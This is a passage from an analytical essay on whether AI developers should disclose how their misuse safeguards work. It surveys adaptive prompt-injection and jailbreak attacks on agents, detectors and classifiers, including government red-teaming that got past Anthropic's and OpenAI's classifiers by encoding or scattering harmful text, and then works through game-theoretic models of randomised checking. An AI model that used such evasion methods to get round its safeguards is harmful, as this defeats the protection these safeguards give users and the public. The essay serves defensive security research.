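A developer may decide what to publish for reasons other than security. Swire's later article, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, separates an owner's security motive from its competitive motive. Poor test results embarrass a company whether or not they help attackers, and a good architecture is useful to rivals. In Anderson's experience, vendors preferred to keep quiet about flaws, partly because a fix could undermine earlier claims of absolute protection. A company that calls its overall test scores a security secret therefore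 deserves some scepticism.

Whether to publish the architecture is the hardest decision, because its value to defenders depends on what the developer does afterwards. If outsiders find flaws and the company repairs them, t grows and everyone's failure rate falls. If the company ignores their reports, publishing has moved attackers some of the way from the table's 50,000 hours towards 10,000 without any extra repairs.

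## Testing a defence against people who know how it works

Anderson's comparison depends on how much a system's testers know. Many designers of AI defences have tested them only with attacks that worked on earlier systems, reporting how many succeed. The people who wrote those attacks knew nothing about the new defence, so a low success rate mostly shows that the defence stops old attacks.

Real attackers adapt in two ways, which *PIPETTE* (2026) names separately. The paper is about protecting AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks such as reading email or browsing the web. A defence-adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and designs his attack around it. An iterative-adaptive attacker may know nothing about the defence but revises his attack after each reply, sometimes hundreds of times for a single task. Hiding the defence's design obstructs the defence-adaptive attacker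 but does much less against one who learns by trying.

*BrowseSafe++* (2026) compared fixed and iterative attacks on seven web-browsing agents. The attacks used prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a page or message that the model reads, so that it obeys him instead of its user. The fixed attacks succeeded on 0.5 to 4 percent of 1,024 tasks. When the attacker could revise his text, with up to 64 attempts per task, he succeeded on 31 to 95 percent. Some of that increase may come from having more attempts, but the models' ranking also changed. Fixed attacks succeeded against Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 0.59 percent of tasks and against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 on 2.05 percent. Revised attacks succeeded against Kimi K2 on 95 percent and against Sonnet 5 on 31 percent.

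### Image classifiers

Researchers who work on image classifiers ran into this problem years earlier. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. The designers claimed that their classifiers would resist adversarial examples even from an attacker with full access to the model and the defence. Such an attacker normally uses the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error fastest. Seven of the nine defences relied on making the gradient useless. That stopped the standard attack programs, but images that fooled the classifier still existed. Athalye and colleagues adapted the programs to each defence, broke six of the seven completely and weakened the seventh. The attacks reduced four of the classifiers to 0 percent accuracy.

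Some defences process each image in a randomly chosen way. Athalye and colleagues assumed that an attacker knows the probability of each choice but not which one will be used. This knowledge was enough to break the defences. It is also enough to break a system that uses a secret seed to select its checks.

By 2020 nearly all designers of image defences ran adaptive tests, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues picked thirteen recent defences and got past all of them in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). Almost all the designers of these thirteen had tried adaptive attacks, but they often reused one that had beaten an earlier defence without fitting it to the new one. The attacks that worked were simpler than the designers' own. All the designers had released their source code or supplied it on request, so Tramèr's group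 could study each defence before attacking it.

Knowing how a defence works is evidently not enough to test it well, since its designer knows it best and can still miss attacks. Athalye and colleagues point out that a tester can discredit a defence with one successful attack, whereas its designer has to show that no attack can succeed. Designers also have less reason to keep looking for attacks once their own tests have gone well. These are reasons to give the design to someone who wants to break it.

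### Twelve defences for language models

People designing defences for language models mostly ignored this experience. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues argue that testing in this field had become worse than it was for image classifiers a decade earlier. The team, which included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested twelve recent defences. Most of the designers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Nasr and colleagues chose and tuned an attack for each defence, using a lot of computing power, and succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them.

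Two of the defences add instructions or markings to the model's prompt. They let through as few as 1 percent of a benchmark's fixed attacks, but more than 95 percent of the adaptive ones. Against one model that its developers had trained to resist prompt injection, the success rate rose from 2 percent with fixed attacks to 96 percent with adaptive ones. The team also attacked four separate detectors, which do much the same job as a safeguard classifier, and succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against three of them and 71 percent against the fourth.

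Google's Model Armor is proprietary, while anyone can inspect the other three detectors. Its secrecy did not appear to help, since it failed as often as two of the open detectors and more often than the third. But the automated attacker received each detector's confidence score as well as its verdict, so this comparison doesn't show how well an outsider who sees only verdicts would do.

Another defence, Data Sentinel, uses a secret word much like a key. It asks a model to repeat the word while ignoring the text being checked, and treats the text as an attack if the model fails to repeat it. The designers reported that it missed almost no attacks. Nasr and colleagues got past it in every case without having to learn the word, because they found attacks that left the model able to repeat it.

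They also held a competition in which more than 500 people tried to beat a selection of the defences for $20,000 in prizes. The competitors had limited information about the systems, but together they beat every scenario. The automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time on a subset that both it and people attempted.

These results don't measure how much effort a successful attack takes. Nasr and colleagues tested whether a defence can be broken at all, and they think one that can be broken with a day's work on a cluster of graphics processors offers no real security. That standard is sensible for a defence that people will rely on for years, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to know how many hours secrecy adds to an attack. Ten of the twelve retests concerned prompt injection, where the attacker usually controls only part of what the model reads, and only two concerned jailbreaks.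 Nasr and colleagues also think detectors are still worth having because they stop unsophisticated attackers.

Some designers now describe stronger attackers without testing against them. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), a paper on a filter that reads prompts, distinguishes between attackers who are unaware of the defence, those who know it exists, and those who know its exact rule. The researchers tested only the unaware attacker. They make no claim about the attacker who knows the rule, and call this a central limitation.

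### What government testers received in 2025

Nasr and colleagues advise companies to tell human testers about every defence in the system. Anthropic and OpenAI did much of this in 2025 for two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both described the work that September, in Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The OpenAI column below covers AISI's tests of safeguards against biological misuse.

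| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Versions from completely unprotected to fully protected | Versions with certain guardrails removed |
| Safeguards | Prototypes before release | Prototypes before release |
| Design | Architecture details and known weaknesses | Details of the design |
| Policy | Specific prohibited requests and evaluation criteria | Internal guidance on biological misuse |
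| Signals | Live classifier scores | The written reasoning of its monitoring models |
| Exemptions | None listed | No account bans, and some safeguards switched off on request |

Neither company lists its classifiers' weights or training data among the things it handed over. AISI confirms in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that both supplied non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

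According to Anthropic, this material let the testers first develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against increasingly strong protection. The documents let them focus on promising areas instead of searching blindly, and the scores helped them improve their attacks.

The testers found that false statements in the text could cause Anthropic's early classifiers to misclassify it. They also got harmful material past the classifiers by encoding it or scattering it among harmless text, and they built automated systems that turned a weak jailbreak into a universal one. Anthropic dealt with some of these problems by patching or improving detection. For one universal jailbreak, it decided that a patch was not enough and restructured the safeguard's architecture to remove the whole class of weakness.

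AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, with meetings about once a week. It sent more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI changed its products, fixed its policy enforcement and retrained parts of its classifiers. AISI also found configuration errors that let harmful material enter or leave the product without any moderation, a problem that better classifiers would not have solved.

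CAISI looked at a different danger, that an attacker might take over ChatGPT Agent while someone else was using it. Early access to the product helped CAISI understand the architecture. It found two weaknesses and at first thought nobody could exploit them. It then combined them with an attack on the model itself, and the combination worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

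Both accounts come from companies that were describing their own cooperation and chose which examples to include. The main findings are still believable, because a company gains little from inventing a universal jailbreak that forced it to rebuild its safeguards.

### OpenAI's objection

OpenAI cautions that AISI had design details, monitor reasoning and an exemption from bans, none of which real attackers would have. It says some of the failures AISI found would therefore be much harder for a malicious user to reach. According to OpenAI, AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger by the end. By then, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many flags, which would probably have led to a ban on an ordinary account.

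This is a good reason not to treat AISI's results as a forecast of what the average attacker will manage. But the objection is about how much time and effort an outsider would need to find a weakness, not whether the weakness exists.

Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, tested whether insiders find weaknesses that outsiders can use. They examined two defences that train a model to ignore injected instructions. When the auditor had versions of the model saved partway through training, which no real attacker would have, attacks that had almost never worked succeeded up to 100 percent of the time against one defence and 96 percent against the other. But an attacker who held only the model's weights from before and after the training could exploit the same weaknesses, and an attack developed on a similar model also worked on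 a defended model released separately. After Yang and colleagues first published their results, other groups, including Nasr and colleagues, broke the defences without any privileged access.

The insider audit therefore gave early warning of attacks that outsiders later found for themselves. But it covered models whose weights an attacker could obtain, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic keep theirs secret.

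Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, attacked commercial classifiers with an automated method whose only feedback is whether the classifier flags each request. They believe it is the first fully automated attack to find universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers, and the first automated one to beat the input classifier of OpenAI's GPT-5 without starting from attacks written by people. An outsider can therefore get past both companies' classifiers without the scores or the monitor's reasoning that government testers received.

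But an attack that learns from flags has to trigger them, which may get the account closed before the attack is finished. OpenAI's objection is therefore much more persuasive about account monitoring than about secrecy.

### What a paired test would measure

Repairs take engineers' time, so a developer still needs to know how much inside knowledge speeds up an attack. To measure this, two teams of similar skill could attack the same safeguard with the same budget and definition of success, with only one team receiving the design documents. If the uninformed team needed four times as many hours, hiding the documents would make weaknesses four times harder to find, and Anderson's λ would be four.

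Comparing the teams' success rates at a single budget can mislead. Suppose that each attempt by the uninformed team succeeds with probability p, and each attempt by the informed team with probability λp, independently of the others. The chances of at least one success in n attempts are

S_out = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ and S_in = 1 − (1 − λp)ⁿ

With p = 0.001 and λ = 4, this gives:

| Attempts | Uninformed team | Informed team |
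|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 4% |
| 100 | 10% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 98% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 100% |

A tester who stopped after 10 or 5,000 attempts would conclude that secrecy hardly matters, while one who stopped at 1,000 would think it very valuable. In every row, the uninformed team needs about four times as many attempts as the informed team, so a paired test should report the attempts, hours or money each team needed.

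*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) already estimates what a systematic attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works more than 75 percent of the time in at least one area of misuse. The testers found many for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so they could give only a minimum cost for the latter two. If testers repeated the search with the developers' documents in hand, they could compare the cost of an attack with and without those documents.

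If the informed team in a paired test does worse than the uninformed team, its attack was poor, because informed attackers can always ignore what they know and so at their best do at least as well as uninformed ones. Athalye and colleagues applied the same reasoning to image classifiers, treating it as a warning sign if black-box attacks beat attacks with full access.

The two teams must work under the same rules about bans, or the test will mix the value of secrecy with the value of account monitoring. Under its arrangement with OpenAI, AISI had the documents, the reasoning, the weakened models and the exemption from bans, so comparing its results with those of ordinary attackers would not show which of these mattered. Anthropic's tests have the same problem. Cunningham and colleagues gave their paid attackers API access to the defended model, while the government testers also had scores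 and documents. The two groups also worked on different versions of the classifiers, so the difference between their results would not measure the value of the documents.

### Experiments that vary what the attacker knows

No company appears to have published a test of a misuse safeguard that compares human attackers who know how it works with those who don't. The closest test in the work of Nasr and colleagues used an automated attacker against MELON, a defence against prompt injection. MELON runs the model a second time with a hidden substitute task and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions in both runs. It relies on the attacker not knowing about the substitute task, so secrecy should matter more here than for most defences. The attacker succeeded 76 percent of the time without any knowledge of MELON and 95 percent of the time with the paper and the code. These results are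 for one model, on which secrecy stopped about one attack in five.

*Persona Guardrail* (2026) tests finer differences in what attackers know. The guardrail decides whether to allow a request by checking it against a list of permitted purposes. Its developers had several AI models attack it with three levels of knowledge: the general architecture, the exact model and prompt structure, and the word-for-word list. The guardrail blocked more than 85 percent of attacks from the most capable model when it had the list, and at least 90 percent in all other cases. Of the three levels, having the list helped attackers most. Even the least informed attackers knew the general architecture, so the test did not include a true outsider. The attacking models also refused to write between 17 and 71 percent of the opening attacks, so a willing person with the same information might do better.

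This result adds a caveat to the case for publishing a safeguard's written policy. The exact list a guardrail uses matches what is actually allowed and blocked more closely than a policy written for customers does, and a developer can publish the policy without publishing the list.

Knowing how a defence works may help an attacker less than being able to retry after seeing the results. *The Model Knows Better* (2026) tests a defence for groups of AI models that answer medical questions together. The researchers tried attacks designed around each step of the defence, and also an attacker who could rewrite his text up to five times after seeing the answers. The attacks designed around the defence succeeded in 3 to 14 percent of 100 cases, and the rewritten attacks in 27 to 35 percent. The rewritten attacks were also stronger without the defence, so these rates exaggerate the difference. Compared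 with the undefended system, the defence prevented roughly 70 to 85 percent of successful design-based attacks and only 45 to 60 percent of successful rewritten ones.

Two kinds of information that government testers received also measurably help attackers. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that attacks were stronger when the attacker could read the defending model's reasoning. OpenAI similarly gave AISI its monitors' reasoning. The paper's attackers also did better when they could store successful strategies for use on later targets. The two teams in a paired test would therefore have to avoid sharing discoveries with each other.

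Classifier scores are the other signal. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports attacks, at five levels of access, on models that judge whether another model's answer is right. It measures the probability that the judge scores a right answer higher than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. This probability fell from 0.655 without an attack to 0.287 when the attacker had full access. When the attacker could see scores, it fell to 0.480, a drop nearly half as large.

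Seeing a very simple classifier's scores can help attackers almost as much as having full access to it. *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?* (2026) tests a small public system that judges whether a person or an AI made an image. After about 2,000 queries, attackers who saw its scores could copy it almost perfectly. Attacks developed on the copy always worked, and they came within 0.003 of the scores that attackers with full access achieved. A commercial safeguard classifier that reads text would be much harder to copy this closely because it is far more complicated.

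On this evidence, withholding a classifier's scores, as developers usually do, probably protects it more than withholding its architecture. It doesn't stop an attack like the one Davies and colleagues built, which uses only the classifier's verdicts, though such an attack presumably needs more requests than one that uses scores.

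## Committing to a defence the attacker can see

The attackers in these tests faced existing defences. A developer can also plan for an informed attacker from the start. The developer assumes the attacker will learn the defence, works out how he would respond to each version it could build, and builds the one that leaves it best off after that response.

Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 described a firm that fixes its output before its competitor does. One player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the other, the follower, observes it and picks his best response, the action with the highest expected payoff for him. The leader can commit to a single action or to a mixed strategy, which chooses at random among several actions with fixed probabilities.

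Some security agencies already plan this way, because they can't guard everything and an attacker can learn a fixed routine. Xu (2016), in *The Mysteries of Security Games*, reports that security games are used to place checkpoints at Los Angeles airport, plan US Coast Guard patrols and assign federal air marshals to flights. Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, propose doing the same for AI oversight, for example to divide reviewers among fields such as coding, medicine and law. They report no trial.

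### Two areas and one thorough check

Suppose a developer can check each request thoroughly for misuse in area A or area B, but not both. It checks for A with probability c and for B otherwise. An attacker who tries A gets through if the system is checking for B. The payoffs below are invented.

| Area | Attacker, if unchecked | Attacker, if checked | Developer's loss, if unchecked | Developer's loss, if checked |
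|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | gains 3 | loses 1 | 6 | 0 |
| B | gains 1 | loses 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

The attacker's expected payoffs are

A: 3(1 − c) − c = 3 − 4c

B: c − (1 − c) = 2c − 1

These are both worth 1/3 to him when c = 2/3. He prefers A if the developer checks for A less often than that, and B if it checks more often. The developer expects to lose 6(1 − c) from an attack on A and 1.5c from an attack on B.

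| Announced c | Attacker's payoff from A | Attacker's payoff from B | His choice | Developer's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | −1 | A | 6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | A | 3 |
| 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.32 | A | 2.04 |
| 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.34 | B | 1.005 |
| 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.6 | B | 1.2 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | B | 1.5 |

The developer does best by announcing slightly more than 2/3, which sends the attacker to B at an expected loss of about 1. At exactly 2/3 the attacker has no reason to prefer either area, so the loss could be 1 or 2. Game theorists often avoid this ambiguity by assuming that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour.

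Larger games can be solved the same way. Conitzer (2016) explains the standard method in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*. For each action the follower might choose, it finds the leader's best strategy among those that would make him choose it, and then picks the best of the results. In the example, the developer loses at least 2 if it steers the attacker to A and at least 1 if it steers him to B. Finding each of these strategies is a linear program, a kind of problem that computers solve quickly.

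### What the commitment adds

If the developer and the attacker choose at the same time, neither can respond to the other. The usual prediction is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. In equilibrium the attacker can't always choose B, because the developer would then check only for B, and the attacker would do better to switch to A. Each side has to randomize its actions so that the other can't gain by switching.

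The developer still checks for A two-thirds of the time. The attacker picks A with the probability q that makes both checks equally useful to the developer:

6q = 1.5(1 − q), so q = 1/5

Without an announcement, the developer's expected loss is (1/5 × 2) + (4/5 × 1) = 1.2. Announcing its strategy reduces that loss by 0.2, although the developer checks for A almost exactly as often as before. The loss falls because the attacker, who used to try A one time in five, now never does. His expected gain is still 1/3.

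But once the attacker has gone to B, the developer would like to check only for B and lose nothing. If the attacker expects this, he will go back to A, and the announcement achieves nothing. Conitzer gives an example in which the leader earns 1 without commitment, 2 by committing to a single action, and close to 2.5 by committing to a mixed strategy. Merely saying that she will take the single action is useless, because the follower knows she would always earn 1 more by breaking her word.

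Instead of fixing c exactly, the developer in the two-area game could promise to check for A at least 67 percent of the time. The attacker would go to B, and the developer would then want to check for A only 67 percent of the time, the minimum it promised. A weaker promise, of at least 50 percent, would leave it with the old loss of 1.2. Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2022) study such partial commitments in general. If the leader's options form a line and she can commit only to one of several intervals that divide it up, her payoff is at least what she would get with no commitment and at most what she would get with full commitment.

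### Why an optimal commitment never hurts

Announcing the wrong strategy can hurt. A developer that announced it would always check for A would lose 1.5, more than the 1.2 it loses with simultaneous moves. Conitzer's example is rock-paper-scissors, where a player who commits to rock will lose, but one who commits to choosing each move with probability one third gives the opponent no advantage.

Rock-paper-scissors is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. In 1928 John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem, which states that the best result a player can guarantee in a two-player zero-sum game is the same whether she or her opponent reveals a mixed strategy first. Announcing an optimal mixed strategy therefore doesn't lower the result she can guarantee. Xu mentions the real case of ticket inspections on metro systems without barriers, where the operator gains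 the fines that fare evaders pay and loses the fares they avoid.

Suppose the attacker in the two-area game gained exactly what the developer lost, which was 6 from an unchecked attack on A, 1.5 from one on B and nothing if the system checked. The developer would then check for A 80 percent of the time and lose 1.2 on average, whether or not it announced this.

When the players' interests differ in other ways, commitment can leave the leader better off. In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) proved that the leader's possible payoffs are at least as high, as a set, as her equilibrium payoffs when both players move at once. Conitzer explains why. Suppose the leader announces the strategy she would have used in the simultaneous game. Every action the follower would have mixed is already a best response to it, so he has no reason to choose anything else.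 If he picks the one she likes best, or she can make him prefer it by changing her strategy slightly, she does no worse than in the simultaneous game, and she may find a different strategy that does better.

*On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) shows when commitment must make the leader strictly better off. In two-player games where no single action has tied best responses and both players mix all their actions in equilibrium, she gains unless her equilibrium strategy is also her cautious strategy, the one that minimises her worst possible loss. In the two-area game, the equilibrium strategy is 2/3 and the cautious strategy is 0.8, so announcing must help.

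These guarantees apply to two-player games. Von Stengel and Zamir found that most of their conclusions fail with three or more players. The two-player game leaves out an AI company's rivals, and an attacker who reads the company's announcement may take his request to one of them.

### Public probabilities, secret draws

The developer in the example can publish that it checks for A 67 percent of the time, but it must not let the attacker know which check the next request will get. If he knew, he would attack B whenever the system was checking for A and A whenever it was checking for B. With c at about 2/3, the developer's expected loss would be

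(2/3 × 1.5) + (1/3 × 6) = 3

If the attacker could see the draws, the developer's loss would be three times its loss when only the probabilities are public. The attacker's expected gain would rise from 1/3 to 5/3. In that case the developer would do better to always check for A, at a loss of 1.5. Conitzer makes the general point that a leader gains nothing by randomising over what to announce, because the follower sees the result before he acts.

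Xu's attacker learns the odds by watching patrols, but he has to plan his attack before the defender draws that day's schedule. Police and air marshals have to prepare schedules in advance, and somebody can steal them. An AI developer can wait until a request arrives to draw which area to check, so there is no schedule to steal, although it has to keep the random seed secret. It should also make a new draw for each request. If it drew once a day for each account, a user could send a mild request to find out which area the system was checking, then spend the rest of the day on the other one. When the draws are independent, he can learn only the odds from past ones, and those are public anyway.

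The argument for publishing the odds doesn't extend to publishing the classifier. In the example, a thorough check always catches an attack. Xu notes that it is simple to allow for checks that sometimes fail. If checks missed one attack in ten at random, the developer would announce a checking rate of about 70 percent and lose about 1.1. But an attacker who has the classifier's weights can look for a request that the classifier misses every time, and if he finds one, he no longer cares how often the classifier runs. The randomised image classifiers in the previous section failed for a similar reason.

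### Deterring an attacker altogether

In the example, the attacker always expects to gain something, so announcing c only steers him to the less harmful area. If he lost 2 instead of 1 from a failed attack, he would expect to lose by attacking either area whenever c was between 0.6 and 2/3. The developer would then lose nothing, even with only one check. Secrecy would be a mistake here, because an attacker who wrongly believed that the developer checked for A half the time would expect to gain 0.5 from attacking it, and some of his attempts would succeed.

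A developer can also deter people from looking for flaws. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, model a race between a defender's testers and an attacker, both searching for the same vulnerability. The defender first commits to how fast it finds flaws before an attack (a rate m) and how fast it repairs them after one (a rate μ). The attacker sees both rates and decides how much effort to spend on searching. He does best to spend none when

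mμ ≥ vr / c_A

Here v is what a working exploit earns him per day, r is how much each unit of effort speeds up his search, and c_A is what that unit costs. Suppose v is $1,000, r is 0.01 a day and c_A is $100. The right-hand side is then 0.1, so the average number of days the defender takes to find a flaw, times the average number it takes to repair one, must be no more than 10. A company that takes ten days to find a flaw and one day to repair it would only just deter him. If repairs took two days, it would have to find flaws in five.

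Below that threshold, the attacker searches, and his chance of winning the race is 1 − √(mμc_A / vr). A defender a quarter of the way to the threshold still loses the race half the time. Faster testing lowers the attacker's chance of success all the way to the threshold, but up to the quarter mark it also makes him search harder to keep up.

Majumdar and Chavan also find that full deterrence often costs more than it is worth. With repair speed fixed, the defender should pay for it only if the cost of raising m by one unit is at most Lc_A / 2vr, where L is its loss per day of compromise. If attackers value the exploit twice as much, deterrence requires twice the rate m, and the most the defender should pay per unit falls by half. When testing costs more than this limit, the defender does better to test at a lower rate and accept that attackers will sometimes succeed.

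Their attacker needs to know only how quickly the company finds and repairs flaws. Publishing those speeds would not reveal where the flaws are, so a company that repairs quickly has a reason to publish them. OpenAI in effect did so when it reported fixing the flaws behind CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent within one business day. But one fast repair is weak evidence of a company's average speed, and one that repairs slowly has no such reason to publish.

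### What has to be true for this to work

A developer that announces a value of c close to the attacker's point of indifference has to know what he wants. If an unchecked attack on A were worth 4 to him instead of 3, he would switch to B only once c passed 5/7, or about 0.71. A developer that announced 0.67 would then send him to A and lose about 2. Announcing 0.72 would prevent this for a slightly larger loss of 1.08, whether the attack is worth 3 or 4 to him. At 0.8 the developer loses 1.2 whichever area he attacks, so it doesn't need to know his motives.

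Kim and colleagues list estimating payoffs among the main difficulties in applying these games to AI. An airport has a known number of terminals, but people can misuse a language model in open-ended ways, and the payoffs can shift quickly as models and attackers change. A developer would probably have to group misuse into a few broad areas and allow a generous margin for error in its estimates.

The benefit of committing also depends on the attacker choosing well. At c = 0.67 he expects 0.34 from B and 0.32 from A, a difference that few people would notice. If he picks A by mistake one time in five, the developer's loss returns to 1.2 and the benefit disappears. A Coast Guard patrol planner that Kim and colleagues cite uses a "quantal response" model, in which attackers usually choose better options but sometimes choose worse ones. The possibility of such mistakes is another reason to leave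 a margin. At c = 0.75 he expects 0.5 from B and nothing from A, so he is less likely to choose wrongly, and the developer loses only 1.125 when he chooses B.

Repeated attempts cause more trouble, because the game gives the attacker one try but a chatbot user can send another request. Suppose he keeps trying until an attack succeeds and loses 1 each time the system catches him. At c = 0.67 he would expect about two failures before he got through on A, for a net gain of about 1, compared with about 0.5 on B. He would choose A, and the developer would lose 6 for certain. The announced odds are useful only if failed attempts carry a larger penalty, for instance if the company closes his account and he can't easily open another.

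Attackers must also believe the announcement, and the developer must keep to it. An attacker can watch a patrol but may be unable to see which check the system ran on his request, particularly if the request was harmless. The developer could let an outside auditor compare its logs with the published odds. The audit would need only past draws, which are safe to share, and would make it harder for the developer to give in to the temptation to check only for B.

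Finally, the attacker has to see the strategy. Xu considers the Stackelberg model appropriate only when attackers observe the defender before acting, and gives plainclothes police as an example of a defence they can't observe. Kim and colleagues concede that full observation is unrealistic for AI oversight, but defend assuming it as a "conservative design principle", since a policy that works when some information leaks should also work when less does.

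The developer often doesn't have to determine whether attackers can see its strategy. Conitzer describes a result for security games in which a guard who can cover several targets can also cover just some of them. In these games, every strategy that is optimal to announce is also an equilibrium strategy when attackers can't see it. The two-area game is of this kind, which is why c was 2/3 in both cases. A developer could use those odds whether attackers know them fully or not at all, although an attacker who knows them only roughly raises further problems.

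## When the attacker sees only part of the defence

In the two-area game, the developer did best by announcing that it checks for area A slightly more than two-thirds of the time. That calculation assumed that every attacker reads and believes the announcement. In practice some won't, and if the developer announces nothing, attackers learn only what they can find out themselves. Since the 1990s, game theorists have studied attackers who see the defence only sometimes, see it inaccurately, watch it only briefly, or see some of its moves but never others.

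### An attacker who may or may not know

Suppose the developer publishes nothing. With probability p, the attacker learns, perhaps from a former employee, the probability c of a check for A. Otherwise he assumes the developer divides its checks evenly between A and B. He then expects to gain 1 from A and nothing from B, so he attacks A.

If c is above 2/3, an attacker who knows it goes to B, where the developer loses 1.5c on average. One who doesn't know it goes to A, where the developer loses 6(1 − c). The expected loss is

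L = 1.5pc + 6(1 − p)(1 − c)

As c rises, L changes at the rate 7.5p − 6. This is negative when p is below 0.8, so the developer should raise c all the way to 1 and check only for A. When p is above 0.8, a higher c makes matters worse, and the developer should return to just over 2/3, the lowest value that still sends informed attackers to B. (Below 2/3 everyone attacks A, and the developer loses at least 2.)

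| Chance p that he knows c | Loss if it checks only for A | Loss if it checks for A just over 2/3 of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 0.38 | 1.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 0.67 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1 |

The developer can also publish c, which raises p to 1 and gives a loss of about 1. Hiding a plan to check only for A gives a loss of 1.5p, so it is better than publishing when p is below 2/3. When p is between 2/3 and 0.8, checking only for A is the best hidden plan, but publishing is better.

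All of this gain comes from the attacker's mistaken belief that coverage is even. If he reasons that a company with so much to lose in A will check only for A, he goes to B and always succeeds, and the developer loses 1.5. The result is the same if he saw the plan, so in calculating this gain, p is really the share of attackers who know the plan or guess it correctly. If all attackers reason correctly, the players are back in the equilibrium of the game without an announcement. The developer checks for A two-thirds of the time, and attackers who can't see this choose A one time in five. The developer then loses 1.2 to attackers who can't see and 1 to those who can, or 1.2 − 0.2p on average, where p is the share who can see. Against attackers who reason correctly, secrecy gains nothing and adds up to 0.2 to the developer's loss.

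In *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues prove the result Conitzer described, that a strategy that is optimal to announce can also be an equilibrium strategy when nobody sees it. They assume that a guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of it. They add that such a strategy remains an equilibrium for every probability p, between 0 and 1, that the attacker sees it.

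The proof starts from the fact that, in the unseen game, the defender's equilibrium strategies are exactly those that minimise the attacker's best payoff. In the two-area game that minimum is 1/3, and only c = 2/3 achieves it. An optimal announced strategy must also achieve the minimum. If an announced strategy left the attacker with more, the defender could increase the coverage of all his favourite targets at once, by amounts that keep them his favourites, and suffer less whichever one he hit. She can do this because the condition lets her adjust each target's coverage separately.

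Korzhyk and colleagues also show what happens without it. A single guard can take one of two routes. The first passes targets 1 and 2, and the second passes targets 3 and 4, two targets that don't tempt the attacker. The defender doesn't mind an attack on target 1 but suffers from one on target 2. If the attacker can see how often the guard takes each route, she announces that the guard will take the first route half the time, which is just seldom enough that he still attacks target 1. If he can't see this, she has no reason to guard targets that nobody attacks, so she always sends the guard along the first route, and he attacks target 2.

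Air marshals have this problem because they fly tours of several flights. They could fly one leg as ordinary passengers only if they committed to not intervening in a hijacking and hijackers believed them. An AI developer has a similar problem if its thorough check covers chemistry and biology together. To cover only chemistry, it would have to ignore evidence of biological misuse that it had already found. Separate checks for each area would avoid this.

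The condition may matter little in practice if the attacker can attack only one target. In randomly generated ten-target games that violated the condition, the announced strategy failed to be an equilibrium strategy in fewer than 6 percent of cases. The result is much less reliable when the attacker can attack several targets at once, as someone misusing a chatbot can.

A safeguard that works mainly by deterring people is worth little if they don't know about it. In an example from Korzhyk and colleagues, a defender has one guard for three targets, and an attacker hits two of them. She loses 11 if he attacks target 1, or 10 if it is guarded. She loses 3 for each attack on targets 2 and 3, or nothing if the target is guarded. If he can see her strategy, she guards target 1 two-thirds of the time, which sends him to the other two, and she loses 5 on average. If he can't see it, guarding target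 1 doesn't deter him and reduces her loss by only 1, so in equilibrium she never guards it. He always attacks it, and she loses 12.5 on average.

### A slightly inaccurate view

An attacker may also see the defence with some error. In 1995 the economist Kyle Bagwell questioned whether a leader gains anything by committing to a single action if the follower's view of it is even slightly unreliable. A small game that Korzhyk and colleagues use for another purpose can illustrate his point. Read it as a developer that either reviews flagged accounts carefully or skimps on the reviews, which always saves it 1. An attacker gains 1 by attacking a developer that skimps, loses 1 by attacking a careful one, and gets nothing if he stays away. The developer's payoffs are these:

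| | He attacks | He stays away |
|---|---|---|
| It skimps | 1 | 3 |
| It reviews carefully | 0 | 2 |

If the attacker can see perfectly how carefully the developer reviews, the developer reviews carefully, the attacker stays away, and the developer earns 2. If the attacker sees nothing, the developer skimps on review, the attacker attacks, and the developer earns 1.

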